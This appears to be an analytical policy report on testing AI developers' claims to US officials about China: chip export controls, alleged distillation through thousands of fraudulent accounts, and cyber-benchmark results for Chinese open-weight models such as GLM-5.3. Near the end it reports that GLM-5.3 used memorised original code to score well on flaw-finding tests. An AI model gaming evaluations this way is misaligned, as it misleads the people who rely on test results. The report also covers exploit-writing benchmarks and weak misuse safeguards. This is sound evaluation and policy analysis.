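Anthropic (2025), which had filed a week before OpenAI and Google, made a quite different claim about China, writing that American chip restrictions "have effectively constrained" rival states from making significant advances in AI. It wanted the government to extend the restrictions to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing limits. It also proposed requiring countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Finally, it wanted to lower the number of chips many countries could order without review, which the diffusion rule set at about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, worth some $40 million.

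Anthropic cited DeepSeek's R1 model to argue for government testing of AI models. In Anthropic's own tests, R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm, though Anthropic acknowledged that the model had no capabilities that directly threatened national security. Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, warning that developers might otherwise move abroad.

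In their submissions, OpenAI said the lead was shrinking and Anthropic said the controls were working. Both could be true if the lead would have shrunk faster without controls. But neither company estimated what would have happened without them, which an official would need to know to decide whether to tighten them.

Market position predicts some of these differences well. Google sells cloud computing abroad and Anthropic mostly buys it, and they disagreed about the diffusion rule as those positions would suggest. Meta used its claims about China to argue for open models. Mistral, a French developer, had little to gain from arguing for American dominance, and according to PYMNTS it asked for antitrust enforcement and international cooperation instead. Market position explains less well why OpenAI made state laws its first request while Anthropic concentrated on testing and chips, since both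 sold access to closed models. This is also a lenient test of the explanation, because a company's stakes are easier to describe once its requests are known.

Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was widely known. DeepSeek therefore probably did not change either company's mind, but its emergence could still strengthen their arguments, which officials have to judge on their merits.

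### Comparing the requests with the plan

The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025. Readers can compare the main requests with the plan's text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Environmental exemptions for data centres, use of federal land |
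| Support for open-weight models | Meta, with some support from OpenAI | A section encouraging them |
| Easier sales of American AI to friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | An export programme for allies |
| Government testing for national security risks | Anthropic; OpenAI if voluntary | Testing by CAISI in partnership with developers |
| Stronger enforcement of chip controls | Anthropic, Google | Monitoring of resale and possible location checks on chips |
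| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No override, but less AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
| Freer use of copyrighted training data | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing |
| Controls on the H20 | Anthropic | Nothing |

Developers got much of what they had asked for. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. This overlap is only weak evidence that developers wrote the policy.

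The administration had made its wishes known before it asked for submissions. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's AI order in January, and Vice President Vance had told a Paris summit in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Companies could adjust their requests accordingly. OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from the president. Anthropic, in Platformer's view, presented its safety concerns as national security to get them heard. If a company asks for what it already expects to get, a match between its request and the government's plan shows that the company predicted the plan well.

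Many people with nothing to sell asked for the same things. The think tank IFP (2025) recommended easier construction of data centres, American open models, government testing and better enforcement of export controls. Washington Technology found that both academic institutions and companies praised open-source AI.

A policy that matches a developer's advice is stronger evidence of influence when the government was unlikely to adopt it anyway. Suppose the administration had a 90 percent chance of speeding up permits without developers' advice and a 99 percent chance with it. Seeing faster permits would then multiply the odds that the advice mattered by only 1.1 (99/90). If a company instead asks for something unusual, which the government would adopt 5 percent of the time on its own and 50 percent of the time on advice, seeing it adopted multiplies those odds by ten. An investigator looking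 for influence should therefore concentrate on unusual requests, distinctive wording and changes between drafts.

Nobody can tell from the published comments who persuaded whom on controls for the H20 chip. The plan omitted these controls, but the government had already begun to require licences for selling the chip to China in April 2025, about six weeks after Anthropic's submission. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having had some influence, but the leaders of the House select committee on China had asked for action on the H20 in January. Axios (2025) also reported in March that Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark were about to meet administration officials and several congressional committees, including the select committee, to press for stronger controls.

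A mismatch between what developers requested and what the government published is equally hard to interpret. The plan left out copyright despite the developers' requests, as Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) noted. But when the president presented the plan, he argued that strict copyright enforcement would hold American companies back against China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. He had either adopted the developers' argument or already agreed with it. Five months later, he went further than the plan on state laws in an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

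### How common the national-interest argument is

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for arguments of this kind in news coverage. They listed 27 ways companies can gain control over regulation, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found at least one narrative justifying the conduct.

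The most common narrative was "regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16 percent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. National interest came third and included warnings about falling behind, national security and "the AI race". Competitiveness came fourth at 12 percent, and complaints about inconsistent rules appeared in 7 percent. The narratives overlap, and OpenAI's complaint about state laws would fit several of them.

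The percentages depend on how the researchers chose the articles. Twenty-five were articles that team members had shared because they concerned regulation and regulatory capture. The other 75, which are a better guide to ordinary coverage, were Reuters stories sampled from the months around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 24 percent of the shared articles and 13 percent of the Reuters stories, and red tape appeared in 28 percent and 11 percent.

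Spotting capture also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the narratives caused any policy. A narrative on their list can still be true, since a rule can slow a country down.

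They also recorded cases of governments adopting the industry's framing, most often together with the competitiveness narrative. But politicians may hold these views without the industry's influence. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in June 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, warned against letting China gain a technological edge, and Senator Jim Banks called beating China in AI the most important contest for America's future. A company that talks about the race to such an audience may be repeating its views as much as shaping them.

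### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

The dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic is a better test because the two companies made opposing factual claims that outsiders could later check. Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, and China had been one of its largest markets. When the diffusion rule appeared in January 2025, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, objected in a statement reproduced by The FPS Review that the rule covered technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs" and would weaken American competitiveness. Three months later, the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* mentions the resulting $4.5 billion inventory charge, which gives some idea of what such decisions cost the company.

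Anthropic has a commercial interest too, though a less obvious one. Its models compete with Chinese ones around the world, and chips that Nvidia cannot send to China are available to American buyers. Anthropic also gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which design chips that compete with Nvidia's. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips.

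The public quarrel began on April 30, 2025, with Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage*. Anthropic called the American advantage in computing power essential to national security and urged the Commerce Department to strengthen the diffusion rule. It wrote that smugglers had taken chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars into China, and cited processors hidden in a false pregnant belly and graphics chips packed with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these examples as "tall tales" and suggested that American companies should concentrate on innovation.

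The examples were poor evidence. Customs officers did catch a woman wearing a false belly in 2022, but she was carrying Intel processors of the kind found in home computers. Nvidia was right to make fun of this, but the joke let it avoid the question of how many AI chips were reaching China by more ordinary means. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

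Later evidence contradicts him. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that favours strict controls, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the total. But in December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. So Anthropic was right that smuggling was substantial, although its most quoted examples did not show this.

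Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, matters to export controls because if it can supply Chinese developers, the controls cost Nvidia sales and achieve little. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Huawei one of the world's most formidable technology companies, and Nvidia argues that keeping American chips out of China gives Huawei a captive market and the money to improve. Anthropic's case for the controls depends on Chinese chips being too few or too weak to replace American ones.

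Estimates of present capacity support Anthropic's position. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending his department's policy, so an outside estimate is stronger evidence. Epoch AI published one in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI put its computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones need more energy for the same work.

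Comparing two data centres cannot give the ratio between two countries' computing capacity, because China might have many medium-sized centres and its companies can rent capacity abroad. The chip shortage is stronger evidence, because spreading chips over more sites does not increase their number.

Nvidia's argument about the future is harder to test. It depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei has spare factory capacity but lacks customers, every order Nvidia loses helps Huawei grow. If Huawei's factories already make all the good chips they can, Nvidia's absence raises Huawei's prices and profits but adds few chips in the short run. Epoch AI's finding that Huawei still produced so little after years of American controls fits the second possibility better. The extra profits could still pay for better factories later, but neither company can prove that they will.

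The evidence supports Anthropic's account of China's chip shortage better than its account of what the shortage had achieved. In March 2025 the company told the White House that chip controls had kept rivals from making significant advances. But in October 2026, with Huawei still far behind in chips, the best Chinese open-weight model was only six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, had put the American lead at six to nine months in July 2026, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). He blamed distillation for keeping the lead so short. If he is right, chip controls alone leave rivals another way to catch up.

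Neither company had the full knowledge that Krishna and Morgan assume experts have. Nvidia does not see every resale of its chips, and Anthropic cannot inspect Huawei's factories. Each company was good at finding weaknesses in the other's case, but prosecutors and independent researchers supplied most of the facts.

The government changed its policy repeatedly. It rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025, allowed H20 sales to resume that summer, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, Amodei compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had by then promised to invest billions in Anthropic, so his criticism suggests that either he believed strongly in the controls or Anthropic had a strong interest in them.

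The proposed GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and some other countries. Nvidia opposed it and likened it to the diffusion rule, Gizmodo reports. Microsoft, a cloud provider, supported it. A company that rents out computing power may dislike limits on its foreign data centres but still welcome priority access to chips.

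### When companies ask for costly rules

Developers sometimes ask for more regulation, which is a good reply to the charge that they use China to escape it. A company that cared only about moving faster than its rivals would be unlikely to volunteer for outside testing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a proposal Amodei published on June 10, 2026, for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Anthropic had already written in March 2025 that if evidence of critical national security risks emerged, the law should require developers like itself to test for them.

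A rule that costs a company money can still raise its profits if it burdens its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs in 1983. Suppose mandatory testing costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of sales for a large developer with $5 billion in sales, but 20 percent for a small one with $100 million, which leaves the market. If the large developer picks up half of the small one's sales and keeps half of that as profit, it gains $25 million, or $5 million after paying for its own tests.

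Anthropic was already testing its models and had let the American and British institutes examine them, so a mandatory test would add less to its costs than to those of a company starting from nothing. Open-weight developers might suffer most. If a test finds a problem after release, a closed developer can change or withdraw its service, but an open-weight developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

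A firm's market position can also shape what it says about domestic rivals. Google generally wanted less regulation, but the procurement section of its 2025 submission suggested that the government consider requiring different suppliers' systems to work together and that it act against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". Those rules would fall hardest on established suppliers of government software, such as Microsoft, whose licensing terms Google had already challenged in Europe.

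None of this proves that Amodei's proposal is a commercial manoeuvre, and not all of its critics thought it was. According to Just Security, Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, accused him of "ridiculous fear mongering", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, complained that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls on frontier models. Neither objection was that Anthropic would profit. The company also took a risk that the arithmetic above leaves out, because officials who gain power over AI models may use it against those who recommended it. Two days after the proposal, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models.

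The details of a proposed rule can help separate the two explanations. If small developers are exempt and the largest pay for the tests, the rule does little to drive out small competitors, so that is probably not why a large developer supports it. If the rule sets a fixed fee for everyone, or requires procedures that only its sponsor already has, officials should ask smaller companies what the rule would cost them.

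## Testing developers' claims about Chinese models

In 2026 American developers told Congress and the public that Chinese companies were copying their models, and that Chinese models were becoming dangerously good at hacking. The copying claim supports the view that Chinese companies depend on American technology, and the hacking claim supports the view that they are close behind. Outsiders could test the models' hacking ability within weeks because the Chinese companies had published the weights, but most of the evidence of copying is in American developers' private logs.

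### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take abilities from American models. Yusuf Mahmood quoted the memo in written testimony to the committee that April, and wrote that companies doing this kind of distillation open fraudulent accounts and send the American model huge numbers of questions. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

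The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could also reach, so a single account might not look suspicious. The accusation therefore depends on linking thousands of accounts to each other and then to a particular company. A developer can try to do this with payment details, network addresses and similarities between prompts, but outsiders have only the totals.

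Both companies stand to gain from the accusation, but in making it Anthropic also admitted that it had answered millions of questions from customers it wanted to keep out. The admission is mildly embarrassing, which makes it somewhat less likely that Anthropic invented the claim.

Even complete logs would record only what someone asked and what the model answered, not what happened to the answers afterwards. A Chinese company might train on the answers or use them to compare Claude with its own model. The prompts may strongly suggest one purpose, but only the company that collected the answers has direct evidence of what it did with them.

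### What the American agencies added

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on what they called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by six companies. Anthropic had already named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February, and the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The companies' targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

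The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. They objected to how these companies were using it and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of this use, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

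The three agencies sell no models and can gather intelligence that a developer cannot, so their advisory is much better evidence than another company's complaint would be. How much better depends on where their information came from. Suppose an official starts with even odds that the accusation is true, and thinks Anthropic would be four times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. The accusation then raises the odds to 4 to 1. If the agencies have separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1. But if they mostly reread the developers' logs, they can rule out fabrication but would repeat any mistake the developers made in linking accounts, so the odds should end up between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1.

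The published totals do not show which of these happened. "Millions of interactions" could refer entirely to Anthropic's 16 million, or the agencies could have counted different ones.

Beyond alleging the harvesting itself, the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* suggests that they based this claim at least partly on the scale of the activity.

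The amount of copied data is a poor guide to how much copying contributed to a model, because a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted would come to 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the data for a model trained on 20 trillion. But in January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several small models with a twentieth as many examples, about 800,000, most of them written by its own R1 model.

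### From harvesting to "much of the PRC's apparent progress"

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. The investigation also covered possible unauthorised distillation (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The committees' third finding begins, "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

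The committees got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies' records can show why American businesses choose Chinese models, but not how Chinese developers trained them. For evidence about training, the committees could turn to classified briefings, the September advisory and the frontier developers they had consulted. OpenAI had sent its accusations to one of the two committees two months before the investigation began. A developer's claim can therefore reach a congressional report by several routes, and a reader who finds it in the memo, the advisory and the report may mistake it for three separate pieces of evidence.

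The committees' finding combines claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Public evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies harvested American models' answers | Anthropic's totals; the three agencies' advisory | American developers; agencies with the logs or their own intelligence |
| They trained their models on those answers | The agencies' description of distillation as a "critical core" | The accused companies; intelligence agencies |
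| Much of their progress depends on it | The committees' third finding | Nobody directly, without training the same model again without the copied answers |

Officials have good reason to believe that Chinese developers harvested answers from American models. To test the claim about how much this helped them progress, officials would need to know how good the Chinese models would have been without those answers, which they can't work out from the number of accounts or tokens involved. Blocking the accounts would be a powerful measure if Chinese developers would be a year further behind without the answers, but would achieve little if the difference were a month.

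Chinese officials and companies have done little to settle this. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations of the same kind, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", but this does not address any particular account or model. In June the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

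Some outside researchers have questioned how much of Chinese models' performance comes from copying. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House argued that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on certain benchmarks. Dualuse, which tests models on security flaws that its own researchers have found, replied that this is no longer always true. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which some people alleged was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, had beaten Opus 4.6 on Dualuse's private test. One flaw in that test allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a major American bank.

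A private test is useful here because Z.ai could not have trained its model to do well on it. But a copy can outperform its original. Suppose Opus solves a certain kind of problem in 30 percent of attempts. A rival can collect its answers and train only on the successful ones, and the resulting model may succeed more than 30 percent of the time. The rival can also add training of its own. So Dualuse's result counts against the White House's claim that copies are always inferior, but it does not show whether Z.ai copied.

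### Hacking ability before GLM-5.3

Claims about what Chinese models can do are easier to settle. In July 2026 the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to write an exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw into a working attack. It gets partial credit for each stage it reaches, and the last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable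 models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

The testers also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing ability rather than willingness to help. They warned that the network had no active defenders and that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

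### What Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with such skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

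Z.ai also had an interest in impressing people. CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that the company had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. A company in that position might well exaggerate its model's abilities, and an American competitor that wanted tighter controls would have little reason to correct the exaggeration.

The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compared this with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but the card lists the 83.8 percent under Fable 5 "with fallback", a version of Anthropic's public model that passes some requests to a weaker one. Either way, GLM-5.3's lead of about 11 of 1,507 tasks means little, because chance alone would typically move the difference between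 two such scores by about 20 tasks.

Z.ai also published tests on which its model did worse. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0 percent for Anthropic's model and 76.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, more than three times as many as GLM-5.2, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

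It is harder to assess Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, which SC Media reported in *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Anyone can now run the model on the same software and count the flaws it finds. But they would need Z.ai's list to check how many of the 2,436 were real, and publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

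### What other testers found

CAISI published its assessment on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far, and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and published its results on October 30. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that in a flawed first attempt, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, far below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute's staff checked the records and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades exploits, so it may have written working code without submitting it.

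The institute changed three settings for how its software handled the model's reasoning between steps, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2's score rose only slightly, to 3.37. The staff could not tell which change had caused the improvement.

The table puts the available ExploitBench results on the same percentage scale.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | How it scored attempts |
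|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | 54.4 | 24.4 | 40.0 | Pooled three "revisions" of each task |
| CAISI, July and September | about 61 | 24 | – | Best of three for GLM-5.3 |
| Japan's institute, first settings | 3.8 | 17.5 | 32.6 | One attempt |
| Japan's institute, new settings | 52.1 | 21.0 | not retested | One attempt |

Z.ai's figure for its own model was about right. CAISI's was higher, possibly because of how it counted attempts. A model with a 20 percent chance of building an exploit in one attempt has a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three (1 − 0.8³). The Japanese result came from single attempts, so it may describe a model just as capable as the one CAISI tested.

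GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain than its lead over GLM-5.2. The Japanese institute improved the settings for the two Chinese models but kept its earlier result for Opus, which might also have scored higher with better settings. Z.ai gave Opus a higher score than the institute did but still put GLM-5.3 well ahead.

The Japanese tests also confirmed that GLM-5.3 was an advance on Kimi K3. It achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 had achieved it on none in July. The institute noted that it had run V8 alone, without a real browser's other defences, and warned that the model might have seen published explanations of these flaws during training.

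Anthropic published its own assessment on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with the restricted Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance would typically shift that difference by about ten, so this test does not distinguish the two models.

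Anthropic's and CAISI's findings are almost the same, though Anthropic's sounds more alarming. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, it is about four months behind. Officials might think China had caught up if they heard only Anthropic's comparison, or that the American lead was safe if they heard only CAISI's. They would need to ask Anthropic how GLM-5.3 compared with Anthropic's best model in September, which was more capable than Mythos Preview.

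The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 longer tasks in which it had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

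GLM-5.3's distance from the best American models depends on the task. It matched them at finding known flaws, got about 70 percent of the score of Anthropic's model on Z.ai's own test of building exploits, and seems to have been much further behind on long attacks. A company could truthfully support either side of a policy argument by choosing which of these results to cite.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust the flaw-finding scores. In one experiment, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model had used a version of the original code memorized in training, which it could compare with the altered code. Z.ai had restricted web access during its CyberGym tests to prevent cheating, but that does not stop a model from using memorized code. Irregular had seen closed models do the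 same, so memorization may also inflate American models' scores.

Several of the testers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse weak.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, questioned how much danger the test results implied. According to Blanco, Lambert observed on October 6 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. The absence of a public link is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but attackers rarely announce which model they used. The chairmen of the two House committees pointed to break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. These break-ins show that attackers use Chinese open-weight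 models, but not whether GLM-5.3 has contributed to attacks.

### Turning test scores into months

Officials often want the gap between countries measured in months. The most detailed public estimate for hacking is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 appeared. It put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The institute's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

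The institute matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On the simulated network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been a frontier model. The headline range is therefore more accurate for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek.

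Small differences in score can change such an estimate a lot. Suppose the best closed models scored 40 in January and 60 in April, and an open-weight model comes out in August. If it scores 60, it is four months behind. If it scores 59, it clearly matches only the January model, so by a strict count it is seven months behind. An analyst who drew a smooth line between the two closed models would estimate a lag of about four months for either score.

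This may partly explain why estimates for GLM-5.3 differ. CAISI estimated about four months, while Epoch AI, using its own index of cyber skills, estimated six to seven. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3's results in Irregular's scenarios followed a progression the firm first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released eight months earlier. These testers used different tasks, and models improve faster on some tasks than on others.

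The British figures also provide a rough check on what developers told the government. In March 2025 OpenAI called the overall American lead in AI "not wide" and "narrowing", and the gap in hacking did narrow over the following year. In July 2026 Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the overall lead at six to nine months, longer than UK AISI's estimate for hacking. A company trying to frighten officials about how close Chinese rivals were would have had reason to give a shorter figure.

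UK AISI thought its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not adjusted its tests to get the models' best performance. The Japanese institute's first attempt shows how large that kind of error can be.

### Rerunning a test and auditing a log

The Japanese institute's mistake did little harm because other people could run the same model. Z.ai had published a score fourteen times as high, and CAISI had published one higher still, so the institute's 0.61 out of 16 was hard to believe. The corrected run took about 74 hours of computing and would have cost about $680 at list prices, which a university, a newspaper or a rival company could afford.

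GLM-5.3's weights stay the same, so every tester who downloads them gets the same file and can test it again next year. The testers also had different interests. Z.ai gained from a high score. Anthropic could use a high score to argue for controls, but also had reason not to make a cheap competitor look too attractive. The American and Japanese institutes had no model to sell. Similar results from testers with such different interests are less likely to reflect a shared bias than similar results from a group of American companies would be.

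Nobody can rerun Anthropic's count of 24,000 accounts in this way. Publishing the logs would reveal what customers typed and how Anthropic detects harvesting, which would help the next company avoid detection. The accused companies cannot answer the charge if they do not know which accounts Anthropic means. An agency with access to the logs could check a sample of them, but the public would then have to trust the agency.

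Having a Chinese model's weights helps only a little in testing these claims. Researchers can look for phrases or patterns that the model shares with Claude. But the web now contains a lot of text written by Claude and other American models, so a Chinese model could have learned those patterns there even if its developer never opened a fraudulent account.

Tests of hacking ability offer some indirect evidence about copying. If Chinese developers could make progress only by copying, they should struggle most to match models they cannot query. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched it at building exploits about four months later. This makes it less likely that Z.ai needed access to a model to match it.

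There are other explanations, though. Z.ai could have learned instead from GPT-5.5, which was released to the public in the same month and in which UK AISI saw a similarly large jump in hacking ability. In its model card, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage that follows the initial learning from text. A developer would probably use copied answers at that stage, but it can also have a model practise on tasks that a computer grades, which requires no American model.

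The House committees' report relies on both kinds of evidence. In their foreword, the chairmen wrote that an "American frontier AI developer" had found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview, which they described as "deemed too dangerous for general release". The date and details match Anthropic's September post. Without the developer's name, readers cannot tell that it built Mythos Preview, decided that the model was too dangerous to release, and competes with Z.ai.

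The chairmen added that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate of four months supports this claim, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months does not. Of CAISI's findings, the chairmen cited only the ranking of GLM-5.3 in that passage. Readers can compare the estimates and repeat the tests, so hiding Anthropic's name does limited harm here. If the committees had relied in the same way on an unnamed developer's logs, readers could not have checked the claim or the interests of the company behind it.

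## Claims about what rules will cost

Developers may tell an official that a proposed rule is too expensive, demands something technically impossible, or will make them lose the market to foreign rivals. They know their own staff, computing bills and engineering plans, and she doesn't. Nobody can test a claim about what a rule will cost until the rule takes effect, and by then she has made her decision. Such claims are harder to check than claims about a Chinese model's hacking ability, which anyone who downloads the model can test.

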